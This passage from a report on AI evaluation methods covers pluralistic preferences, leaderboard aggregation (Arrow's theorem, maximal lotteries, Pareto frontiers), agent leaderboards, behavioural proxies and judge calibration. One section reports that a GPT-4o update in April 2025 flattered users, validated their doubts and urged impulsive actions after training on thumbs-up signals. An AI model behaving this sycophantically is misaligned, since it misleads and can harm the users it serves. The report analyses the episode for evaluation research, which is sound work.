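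The case for a shared score also has limits. The pooled model got about a third of pairs wrong, and the accuracy measure counted every pair equally, whether the participant barely preferred one answer or thought the other was dangerous. Personal weights slightly improved predictions of the ratings, but not of their order.

### What people ask for in their own words

The importance ratings were also limited because participants could only rate attributes the researchers had listed. Participants in PRISM also wrote instructions for an AI in two to five sentences. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) classified 1,500 of these answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49%, and every other value appeared in fewer than 25%.

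People also meant different things by the same word. Some who wanted truthful answers asked for sources, others for expert opinion, and others for unpopular views. In this report's terms, the first group wants grounding, and the others disagree about what counts as evidence of correctness. Two stakeholders could both put a weight of 0.4 on "truthfulness" and still rank the same answers differently. Some people also asked for models that behave like humans or have strict safeguards, while others rejected both.

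The percentages measure what came to mind, which can differ from what people value. The answers averaged 40 words, and 51% of people didn't mention truthfulness. PRISM's average importance rating for factual answers was 89, so these people weren't indifferent to it. The classification is also uncertain, because two people who independently coded the same answers had an agreement score of 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

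Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that frequent false claims from well-funded models suggest that current training methods fail to identify people's preferences. This inference is weak, because a developer can know that users want accuracy and still be unable to deliver it. Their stronger argument is that many participants distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if asked, which a vote between two answers to one prompt can't capture. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that people rewarded length more when their own prompt was long or the topic was controversial, so a single fixed weight on length wouldn't suit even the same person on different occasions.

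### The same advice for different users

So far, the answer's attributes have been the same for everyone, even if raters perceived them differently. Harm is an exception because it can depend on who follows the advice. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues give the example of advice on getting in shape for a big event, which includes eating slightly less but at least 1,200 calories a day. This advice suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

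They tested how much this matters using health and finance questions answered by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who reported professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, illness and isolation. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for each profile. Averaged across the three models, the scores were:

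| User described to the judge | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Generic user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. A company that requires a score of at least 4 would approve the average answer if its evaluator knew nothing about the user, but would reject it for the most vulnerable users.

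Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could get safer answers by describing their circumstances in the question. They added one, three or five facts from each profile to the prompts and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable users, the safety score rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to disclose, and the two lists largely overlapped.

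The study's main weakness is that no human experts checked the judge's scores. A judge given a profile full of debts and illnesses may lower its score because the prompt seems to call for a lower one, even if the advice would do no particular harm. The direction of the effect is plausible and was the same for all three models in both fields, but its size is uncertain, as is whether human raters would make the same adjustment.

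If the effect is real, evaluators need a separate harm score for each kind of user, and they can't get the same result by changing the weights. In the medicines example, answer B has a harm score of 0.7 for everyone. A patient with kidney disease might need a score of 0.3, and an evaluator who kept the 0.7 would overstate B's utility for that patient under any positive weight on harm. HUMAINE participants at least judged answers to their own questions and knew their own circumstances. Raters who judge answers to somebody else's prompt can only guess at that person's circumstances, unless the evaluator describes the user to them.

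## Votes on public leaderboards and the combination of stakeholders

People also judge answers to their own questions on public leaderboards. The best-known is LM Arena, where a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site combines everyone's votes into one ranking, and its method determines how much each kind of user's votes count.

### How an arena turns votes into a ranking

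*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site ranks models. The site favours pairs of models whose votes will most reduce uncertainty in the scores, regardless of who the user is. It then fits a Bradley–Terry score to each model. Because some pairs come up more often than others, it divides each vote's contribution by the probability of drawing that pair. Models whose confidence intervals overlap share a rank.

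The division makes the fit behave as if every pair of models had been compared equally often. With enough votes, the fit therefore ranks models by their Borda count (their average win rate against all the other models), even when voters want different things.

Suppose 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Each model beats every later one with 60% of the votes, so the leaderboard runs from a to f. Haghtalab and colleagues construct another population, of ten equal groups, that produces the same vote shares. In that population, everyone ranks f fourth and has a, b or c as their favourite, so any user who tries the top three models will find their favourite. In the first population, those three models are the worst three for 40% of users, whose favourite, f, is last on the leaderboard.

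### Adding up utilities

If an evaluator knew people's utilities instead of their votes, the strongest argument for a single score would be a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences and the preferences used to choose for the group all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Under these assumptions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

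The theorem doesn't supply the weights. In the medicines example, answer B wins with equal weights, but A wins if the patient's weight is more than 1.9 times the pharmacist's. Harsanyi's axioms also don't provide the common unit of utility needed to define "equal weights".

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967. Suppose two patients need the only available dose of a drug, and each would gain 1 unit of utility from it. With equal weights, giving it to the first patient produces the same total utility as tossing a coin to decide who gets it. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, but a group that prefers it violates the independence axiom.

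### Arrow's theorem and cycles among metrics

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950 covers the case where the only information is how each voter ranks the options. With at least three options and two voters, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of rankings and always returns a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every voter ranks A above B, the result does too.
- The result for A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.
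- No single voter's preferences always decide the result.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating each metric as a voter. Suppose three metrics rank three models as follows:

| | Accuracy | Safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and cost, B beats C on accuracy and safety, and C beats A on safety and cost. Each of these wins is by two metrics to one, so a majority vote across the metrics gives a cycle and no ranking.

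Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in results from HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. In formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models (0.65), followed by Qwen1.5 (0.49) and GPT-3.5 (0.40). Qwen1.5 was the fastest and GPT-4 the slowest. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers (1.00 bytes), followed by GPT-4 (1.17) and Qwen1.5 (2.00). On two of the three metrics, therefore, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. They searched across models and metrics and found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

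The formal logic cycle arises partly because a majority vote ignores the size of each lead. GPT-3.5's lead over GPT-4 in length, a sixth of a byte, counts as much as GPT-4's lead of 25 points in accuracy. A weighted sum can't produce a cycle, because it gives each model a single number. It avoids Arrow's result by using the sizes of the differences, which again requires a common unit.

Averaging each model's ranks also prevents cycles, but it violates the independence condition. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models by average rank on accuracy, time and length. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed only Claude down a place on time. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 subjects.

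### When the metrics give a consistent ranking

Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every possible combination of rankings. Real metrics may produce only some of them, and Gordienko and colleagues test three restrictions under which a majority vote meets the remaining conditions:

- Rankings are single-peaked if the models can stand in a line such that each metric has a best point and performance falls on either side of it. With three models, this means that at least one is never last.
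- Rankings are group-separable if every set of three or more models splits into two parts, with each metric placing one part entirely above the other. With three models, at least one is never in the middle.
- Rankings are distance-restricted to degree 1 if any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The guarantees for single-peaked and group-separable rankings also require an odd number of metrics. The cycle above fails all three tests because each model is last once and in the middle once, and the accuracy and safety rankings order two pairs differently.

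The researchers checked 83 sets of models with 42 combinations of metrics, drawn from four versions of accuracy and two measures of efficiency. In 46.5% of the resulting 3,486 settings, at least one restriction held in all 57 subjects. Single-peakedness held in all subjects in 40.9% of settings, group separability in 34.7% and the distance restriction in 13.2%.

The choice of metrics made a large difference. These are the shares of individual subject results that passed, using three metrics at a time:

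| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majority ranking without cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.4% | 88.3% | 99.9% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.8% | 53.6% | 80.8% |

The 99.9% is less reassuring than it looks, because two versions of accuracy that agree will always outvote efficiency, and the result is then just the accuracy ranking. Choosing which metrics get a vote sets weights, and listing one quality twice doubles its weight.

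The last row is closer to a real trade-off. A majority vote gave a consistent ranking in four cases out of five, often even when the restrictions failed, because the restrictions are sufficient but not necessary for consistency. None of the metrics measured harm or grounding. Results on other data were weaker. In OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only four of 80 datasets met a restriction, though 40 gave a consistent ranking.

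When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other one. Such a model existed for another 21 OpenML datasets. If there is none, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and the user chooses within that group according to their priorities. The group was smaller than the full set of models for 18 of the remaining 19 datasets.

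### Places for large minorities

A consistent majority ranking can still fail to reflect the preferences of 40% of users. Haghtalab and colleagues address this with local stability, a condition from research on electing committees. The top k models in a ranking are locally stable if, for every model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all of the top k. A ranking is stable if this holds for every k.

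Suppose a leaderboard has three near-identical models, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and a different one, Y. Votes between the Xs split evenly, 60% of users prefer any X to Y, and 40% prefer Y to all the Xs. Each X has an average win rate of (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6)/3 = 53%, against 40% for Y, so the Xs fill the top three places. A top three is unstable if more than 33% of users prefer the same excluded model to all three, and here 40% prefer Y.

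Moving Y up to third place solves the problem. If the majority's favourites are evenly divided among the Xs, only 20% of users prefer the excluded X to everything in the new top three. The rule guarantees a smaller minority only a lower place. For example, if Y had 30% support on a leaderboard with more copies of X, the rule would guarantee Y a place only in the top four.

The algorithm fills the k places in rounds:

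1. It finds a lottery over small groups of models that is approximately stable, on average, for the users still unsatisfied.
2. From that lottery, it picks the group that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied. A user counts as satisfied if their favourite in the group is at least as good as their favourite in about a quarter of the groups the lottery might draw.
3. It sets the satisfied users aside and repeats the process for the rest.

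The first group gets about half of the places, the next a quarter, and so on, while each round leaves at most about a quarter of the remaining users unsatisfied. Ignoring sampling error, at most 1/(k/2 × 1/4) = 8/k of users can be satisfied in the first round and still prefer a given outside model to the whole top k. The limit is 4/k for the second round, 2/k for the third, and so on, so the total is at most 16/k, or 16 times the limit for exact stability.

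That guarantee is trivial for lists of up to 16 models, because 16/k is then at least 100%. To produce a full ranking, the method selects groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and lists the new members of each group in turn. This multiplies the bound by four, so the guarantee is trivial for any list shorter than the top 65. The case for using the method on an ordinary leaderboard therefore depends on how it performs in tests.

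Haghtalab and colleagues tested the new ranking method on simulated users, because it has to choose which models each user compares and so can't use LM Arena's stored votes. They based the simulation on the site's 2025 votes for 20 leading models. Each simulated user had a ranking close to the Bradley–Terry ranking for one of the 20 largest categories of prompt. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the site's method violated stability for the top four and top five. With more variation within categories, it failed only for the top five, and with a great deal of variation it never failed. The new method's ranking was stable for top lists of every length in all three cases. A simpler version that adds one model at a time was also stable throughout, though it has no comparable guarantee.

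These results show that the standard ranking can fail on realistic preferences, though only at one or two lengths. The simulation also assigns each user to one category, while a real user may want help with both code and letters. Collecting the data would also be harder, because the number of comparisons needed per user grows roughly in proportion to k, and early LM Arena users averaged fewer than three votes each.

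### Drawing a model at random

A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a rank. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, start from the margin of each model i over each model j,

Mᵢⱼ = (wins for i − wins for j)/(comparisons of i and j).

The lottery assigns each model i a probability pᵢ such that a model drawn from it has an average margin of at least zero against any fixed opponent. A linear program finds these probabilities by maximising t, subject to Σᵢ pᵢMᵢⱼ ≥ t for every j. The highest possible t is always 0, so such a lottery always exists.

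Suppose model A beats model B with 80% of the votes, B beats model C with 60%, and C beats A with 60%. The margins are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the maximal lottery picks A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%. The lottery's average margin against B, for example, is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0. C gets the highest probability because B, the only model that beats it, loses heavily to A.

If one model beats every other, the lottery always selects it. Adding an exact copy of a model only splits that model's probability between the two, so a company can't gain by entering near-duplicates.

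But the method doesn't protect minorities. Every X beats Y by 60% to 40%, so Y gets a probability of zero. Khalaf and colleagues found a similar problem in LM Arena's data, where the lottery selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though that model did noticeably worse with users writing in some languages.

The proposed solution is a robust lottery, which maximises the worst average margin over a range of possible populations. An evaluator divides users into groups and chooses ρ, the largest share of the total weight that may move between groups. At ρ = 0, the result is the ordinary maximal lottery, and at ρ = 1, the lottery allows for any mix of groups.

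In the example with X and Y, the groups make up 60% and 40% of users. At ρ = 0.2, the majority's share could range from 40% to 80%, so X's margin over Y could range from −0.2 to 0.6. If X has probability p, the worst results are −0.6(1 − p) against X and −0.2p against Y. These are equal at p = 0.75, so X gets a probability of 75% and Y gets 25%. At ρ = 1, each gets 50%.

The test used 37,109 LM Arena votes covering 23 models, grouped by prompt language (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese). At ρ = 1, the lottery included Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. As ρ rose, the win rate on votes held back for testing improved in the worst-served group and fell slightly in the best-served groups. At ρ = 0, the lottery's overall win rate was about 6 percentage points higher on the votes used to compute the lottery than on the held-back votes. At ρ = 1, the gap was only about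 2 points, so the robust version was less sensitive to chance patterns in the data.

Some of the apparent disagreements between languages may also be due to chance, because they are based on few votes. Gemini 2.0 Flash was ahead of Opus 4 on Chinese (5 votes), Polish (17) and Russian (10) prompts, and behind on English ones (54). Khalaf and colleagues prove a bound on the error from misjudging the size of each group, but the proof treats the margins within each group as known, so the bound doesn't cover errors in those margins.

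A robust lottery also protects only groups recorded in the data. LM Arena's data identified only the language of the prompt. On HUMAINE, the researchers divided people by ethnic group and political affiliation, although age had shifted models' ranks about twice as far as either. A locally stable ranking protects any large minority without group labels, but it needs many votes from each user.

### Keeping every undominated model

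Another approach scores each model separately on each objective and keeps every model that might be someone's best choice. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, remove a model only if another model is strictly better on every objective. This condition is slightly stricter than ordinary Pareto dominance, because a tie on one objective is enough to keep a model. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier, which includes at least one best model for anyone who values a weighted sum of the objectives with no negative weights.

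Their algorithm, VB-EGE, assumes a Bradley–Terry model for each objective and works in phases:

1. Each undecided model meets randomly chosen opponents on every objective. Its share of wins estimates its Borda count, which ranks models in the same order as their latent scores.
2. The algorithm calculates how clearly each undecided model is on or off the frontier. If another model leads it by 0.10, 0.04 and 0.20 on three objectives, for instance, the gap is 0.04.
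3. It accepts or rejects the model with the largest gap, provided the gap exceeds a margin of error, and repeats this until no gap is large enough.
4. It starts a new phase with about half the margin of error, which takes about four times as many votes per undecided model.

Shan and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the correct frontier with any chosen probability below 1, provided every gap is positive. The number of votes it needs grows with the number of objectives and with the sum of 1/gap² over the models. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

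They tested it on votes from three arenas, with types of task as the objectives. At a 95% confidence level, the results were:

| Arena | Objectives | Models | Vote records | Models on the frontier | Comparisons used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Arena | 5 | 35 | 73,135 | 3 | 86.8 million |
| Search Arena | 9 | 8 | 4,305 | 5 | 124.3 million |
| VisionArena | 8 | 12 | 23,458 | 3 | 8.8 million |

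The algorithm found the correct frontier in all 100 trials on each dataset, and three simpler methods needed between 1.2 and 301 times as many comparisons. But it repeatedly drew from the same stored votes, using over a thousand times as many comparisons as there were LM Arena records. The correct frontier was also defined by those stored votes, and it may differ from the one that unlimited new votes would show. In Search Arena, each score is based on about 120 votes, so its standard error is nearly 5 percentage points, while the smallest gap is under half a point. The frontier of five models out of eight may therefore reflect noise as well as real trade-offs.

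The frontier also depends on how evaluators treat ties. The main analysis left out ties and votes that both answers were bad, which made up 27.5% to 38.0% of the records. Counting each as half a win added a fourth model, MiniMax-M1, to the LM Arena frontier of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Fitting a statistical model of ties instead also added MiniMax-M1 but removed ChatGPT-4o. The frontiers for the other two arenas stayed the same.

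Separate scores for each task don't show disagreement within a task. If Y loses to X by 60% to 40% on every task, it is off the frontier, however strongly its supporters prefer it.

### What an agent leaderboard measures

Leaderboards for agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks) usually rank them by the share of tasks completed. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, points out that the same runs can also be scored by success after reweighting the tasks to match a different workload, or by success net of cost, as well as by success on the tasks as released.

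If one agent completes 80% of tasks at $2 per task and another completes 76% at $0.50, the first ranks higher by success rate. Net of cost, it ranks higher only if a completed task is worth more than $1.50/0.04 = $37.50 to the buyer, by the same kind of break-even calculation as for the price of an error. The two rankings can therefore disagree without either being wrong. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Huang found that including cost changed which system ranked first.

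Benchmark results also depend on how success is counted and judged. Counting a task as completed if any of four attempts succeeded raised tau2-bench scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. That score is useful only when someone can check every attempt. On AgentRewardBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under expert labels, but GPT-4o ranked first under labels from GPT-4o-mini.

Even when everyone agrees on the measure, a small difference in rank may mean little. Two leading entries on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had success rates of 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two tasks in 500. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten, naming a winner only if it led by at least 2 points and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Only five pairs had a winner that stayed the same when each code repository counted equally, and 39 were too close to call. After a correction for making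 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner.

### The case for one recommendation

Someone choosing a chatbot will probably subscribe to only one, and a list of probabilities or undominated models leaves them to choose among several. This is a good reason to publish a single recommendation when one model is best for nearly everyone. But a maximal lottery also yields a single model when one beats every other, because it gives that model probability 1, and a Pareto frontier contains only one model if that model leads on every objective.

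The methods differ when users are divided, as with the three Xs and Y:

| Method | Result | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry ranking | The Xs, then Y | One model that suits the 60% |
| Locally stable ranking | Y in the top three | A short list to try in order |
| Maximal lottery | Only Xs | One model, unaffected by copies |
| Robust lottery at ρ = 1, groups recorded | Half Xs, half Y | A way to divide requests between models |
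| Pareto frontier, if the groups vote on different tasks | The Xs and Y | A choice by task |

If the Xs tie exactly, the frontier keeps all three, so it can contain many copies that a lottery would treat as one model.

A company that must set one default for everyone can satisfy 60% of these users with an X. If it draws from the robust lottery for each request, it satisfies only 50% on average, but no group always loses. This is the same conflict between total utility and fairness as in Diamond's example. If users can choose for themselves, the company can offer an X and a Y and satisfy nearly all of them, so a shortlist is better than a lottery whenever trying two models is easy.

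A site can also ask each user what they need and then recommend one model. In the LM Arena data, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only undominated model for someone interested in general questions, code and maths, although the full frontier had three models. Haghtalab and colleagues mention an existing method, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which ranks models separately for each prompt. Asking about the task is probably more useful than asking about the person, since demographic information made predictions of individual ratings in PRISM slightly worse.

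## Evidence from user behaviour and real-world outcomes

Few users of an AI system vote on a leaderboard, but most leave traces of what they did with an answer. They click links, copy text, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and return the next day or stay away. This data is inexpensive to collect, and it comes from people with real questions who know their own circumstances.

These signals are only proxies for utility. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people reply to posts that anger them, click to find out more about something, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. With AI answers, a patient may ask a follow-up question because the first answer was useful or because it was confusing. Patients often give a thumbs-up before acting on the advice, so the rating can't reflect whether the advice worked. An employee may use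 a chatbot every day only because the company pays for no other.

### Anchoring behaviour to value

To combine many signals into one score, companies usually give each signal a weight. Milli and colleagues object that it is hard to tell whether such weights capture value, and that the right weights change over time. For example, when Twitter began playing videos automatically, a view probably became weaker evidence that the user wanted to watch.

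They instead treat value as a latent variable, V, which is 1 if the user valued an item and 0 otherwise. An item's score is the probability that V is 1, given everything the user did. To estimate this probability, the company needs an anchor, a signal whose link to value it is willing to assume. One example is a "report" button, which people almost never press on something they value. This anchor is a behaviour, unlike the anchor questions, in which raters judge whether an answer is acceptable.

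The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

- It carries information about value whatever else the user did.
- It doesn't influence the other recorded behaviours. It is usually the last thing a user does with an item.
- Once a user gives this signal, it is equally strong evidence about value whatever led up to it.

Suppose a help site shows previews of AI answers, and users can open an answer, copy from it or press "not helpful". The company assumes that nobody presses the button on an answer they valued, and estimates that 30% of opened answers had no value to the user. If users press the button on 3% of opened answers, all the presses come from that 30%, so an opened answer without value has a 3/30 = 10% chance of getting one. Suppose that among opened answers that users copied from, 0.5% get a press. Then about 0.5/10 = 5% of them had no value, so there is about a 95% chance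 that a user who copied from an answer valued it.

This calculation assumes that users who copy a worthless answer are as likely to press the button as users who don't. A patient who copies a wrong dose may not know it is wrong, and so won't press the button. The method therefore measures value as the user perceives it at the time.

Milli and colleagues applied the model to three days of Twitter notifications sent to millions of users. They used the "See less often" button as their anchor, assuming that users never pressed it on notifications they valued. They also needed to know how often people open notifications they value and ones they don't. They made a rough estimate by comparing notifications sent at random, which they assumed had no value, with ones chosen by an algorithm, half of which they assumed had value.

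The table gives the estimated probability of value after some of the behaviours, starting from 50%:

| Behaviour | Button assumed not to depend on opening | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Turned off notifications | 0% | 0% |
| Clicked on the notification in the app | 32% | 65% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 44% | 69% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Marked as a favourite | 67% | 95% |
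| Retweeted | 72% | 96% |

In the first version, opening a notification counted as evidence against its value. People often look at a tweet before deciding they want fewer like it, so opened notifications get more presses. The same error would occur on the help site. If half of all answers have no value and 2% of all answers get a press, a company that ignores whether answers were opened would put the press rate for worthless answers at 4%. Since 3% of opened answers get a press, it would then conclude that 75% of them were worthless, rather than the correct 30%.

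The full model also captured an interaction between signals that a weighted sum would miss. A long session in the app implied a 91% chance of value if the user had entered through the notification, but only 64% if they were already in the app when they clicked the notification.

The evidence that the model measures value is thin. Milli and colleagues checked whether the behaviours came out in a plausible order, but they had added the link between opening and the button after an implausible result, so the check is partly circular. The estimates for clicks and opens also follow from the assumptions about random and chosen notifications, without the anchor. The result for people who turned off notifications is more persuasive, because the model estimated that they saw no value without using opting out as its anchor. Surveys of what users valued would be a stronger test, and Milli and colleagues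 list them among the evidence a company should collect.

### GPT-4o in spring 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

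OpenAI trains such models to write responses that score well on several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model, so the combined reward works as a scalarisation.

OpenAI's April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

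An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and a flattering one scores 0.6. On any signal that favours agreeable answers, the honest answer scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The flattering answer wins once the agreeable signals have more than a third of the total weight. Adding one such signal with a weight of 0.2 leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.08. Adding a second raises their combined weight to 0.4 and puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.04.

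OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update before release generally looked good, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

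The A/B test was a poor check on the update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses, the same kind of signal the update had added to training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in both training and the test, so adding test users wouldn't have exposed the problem.

OpenAI concluded that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, should be able to block a release even when A/B tests look good. In effect, this adds a pass/fail requirement alongside the weighted score. The company also said it would add evaluations for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.

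In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised users a choice of personalities, since one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. Long-term satisfaction would reflect harms that users eventually notice, but it could miss the harm of flattery, which some users may enjoy for years.

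An anchor might not have helped either. The thumbs-down is a natural candidate because, as OpenAI notes, it usually means something went wrong. But people who like being flattered have little reason to press it, so the model would infer that they valued the flattery.

The episode is good evidence that a misleading proxy can pass a large company's normal checks. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs data, because OpenAI's explanation is a preliminary account of its own mistake and doesn't measure how much each change contributed.

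### Popular answers and the answers AI models write

AI judges don't depend on users' approval, but their preferences may be only weakly related to what users respond to. For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Because raw vote totals also depend on how many people saw the question, they ranked answers by votes within each question and divided them into four levels of engagement.

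For 900 of the questions, they took one real answer from each level and asked models from four families to write an answer aimed at the same level. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the four models that wrote answers, then scored every answer, including its own, on three dimensions:

- Logic covers structure, evidence, depth of reasoning and treatment of counterarguments.
- Affect covers emotion and appeals to shared values.
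- Expression covers readability, rhetoric and memorable phrasing.

These scores closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 100 questions, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94.

The next table shows how strongly each dimension correlated with engagement level. For real answers, this level comes from users' votes, and for answers written by DeepSeek-V3.2, it is the model's target level.

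| Answers | Logic | Affect | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, subjective questions | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| AI, subjective questions | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Real, objective questions | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| AI, objective questions | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Zhang and colleagues call this "logic overbinding", because the models' answers depend on explicit reasoning much more than real engagement does. The gap is largest for logic, but the models' answers also rise on the other two dimensions. A model asked for a more popular answer apparently writes one that is stronger on all three, while real votes are only weakly related to any of them.

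AI judges also predicted votes poorly. When they scored the four real answers to each question, their average rank correlation with engagement ranged from −0.13 for ChatGPT to 0.18 for Claude. A simple predictor trained on the detailed scores for logic, affect and expression reached 0.36, so the text contains some information about popularity that the judges missed.

The researchers then reduced the gap by finding passages that over-explained, masking them, and having a model rewrite them without changing the answer's position or facts. This moved the AI answers' scores an average of 54% closer to those of real answers across four model families.

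### Is engagement the better target?

The gap alone isn't a reason to distrust AI judges, because votes aren't a direct measure of how good an answer is, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that they are. Votes also depend on when an answer appeared, who wrote it and how the site ranked it, and comparing answers to the same question doesn't remove these influences. Most voters didn't ask the question themselves, so they may upvote a joke about a drug interaction that would be no use to the patient who asked.

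The study's own human evaluation gives further reason for doubt. One hundred students compared AI answers with real ones and chose which they would rather like or endorse. They preferred the plain AI answer in 60.4% of 134 pairs (95% confidence interval 52% to 68%), although they thought the real answer looked more human in 93.3%. The rewritten answers won 67.4% of their comparisons. The confidence intervals for the two preference rates overlap, so it is unclear whether moving closer to popular answers made people like the AI answers more.

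The students' choices are also a proxy, because the students judged other people's questions without acting on the answers. Seeing both questions on one page may have influenced their replies too. Their choices and the site's votes favour different things, so an evaluator can't treat either as the correct standard for judging the other.

Engagement is a reasonable target when a stakeholder values it. A discussion site earns money from activity, so its value function may give votes considerable weight. But the company is wrong to present its own utility as the reader's. For someone who asks about two medicines, the best answer may be a plain one that ends the visit, though it would look like a failure if judged by session length.

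### Calibrating a judge to a trusted score

If an evaluator knows which outcome matters but can measure it only occasionally, a proxy that is easier to measure can help estimate it in the remaining cases. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a method in which an AI judge scores every answer, and the evaluator collects trusted labels for a small sample and learns how the scores relate to those labels. The predicted label never falls as the judge's score rises, unless the evaluator also adjusts for another factor, such as answer length.

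For example, answers that the judge scores at 0.9 might average 0.8 on the trusted scale, and answers it scores at 0.6 might average 0.5. A new system that gets 0.9 on half of its answers and 0.6 on the rest has an average judge score of 0.75 and a calibrated score of 0.65.

That figure is right only if the same relationship holds for the new system, which may have learned to write in a style the judge overrates. The evaluator therefore collects trusted labels for some of the new system's answers. If these labels average 0.55 where the calibration predicted 0.65, the average error is −0.10. When the error is too large to be due to chance, the evaluator recalibrates or declines to report a score for that system. Landesberg and Narayan recommend about 50 to 200 labels per system for this check.

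The test of the method used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena. Five systems answered each prompt: Llama 3.3 70B, a second run of the same model, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version told to give confusing, low-quality answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted labels.

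| | Uncalibrated judge | Calibrated, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems in the right order | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Typical error in a system's score (0 to 1 scale) | 0.083 | 0.026 |
| 95% intervals that contained the trusted average | 0% | about 95% |

These figures are averages over many sample sizes and shares of labelled answers. With trusted labels for 5% of answers, the method could order 99% of pairs correctly at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling every answer.

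In the first column, the raw judge usually ranked the systems correctly, but none of its confidence intervals contained the true value. This can happen when a judge overrates every system by a similar amount, which preserves the ranking but shifts every interval upward. If a judge adds 0.08 to every score and the interval extends only 0.01 on either side, the interval misses the true value. Using more prompts narrows the interval but doesn't remove the error.

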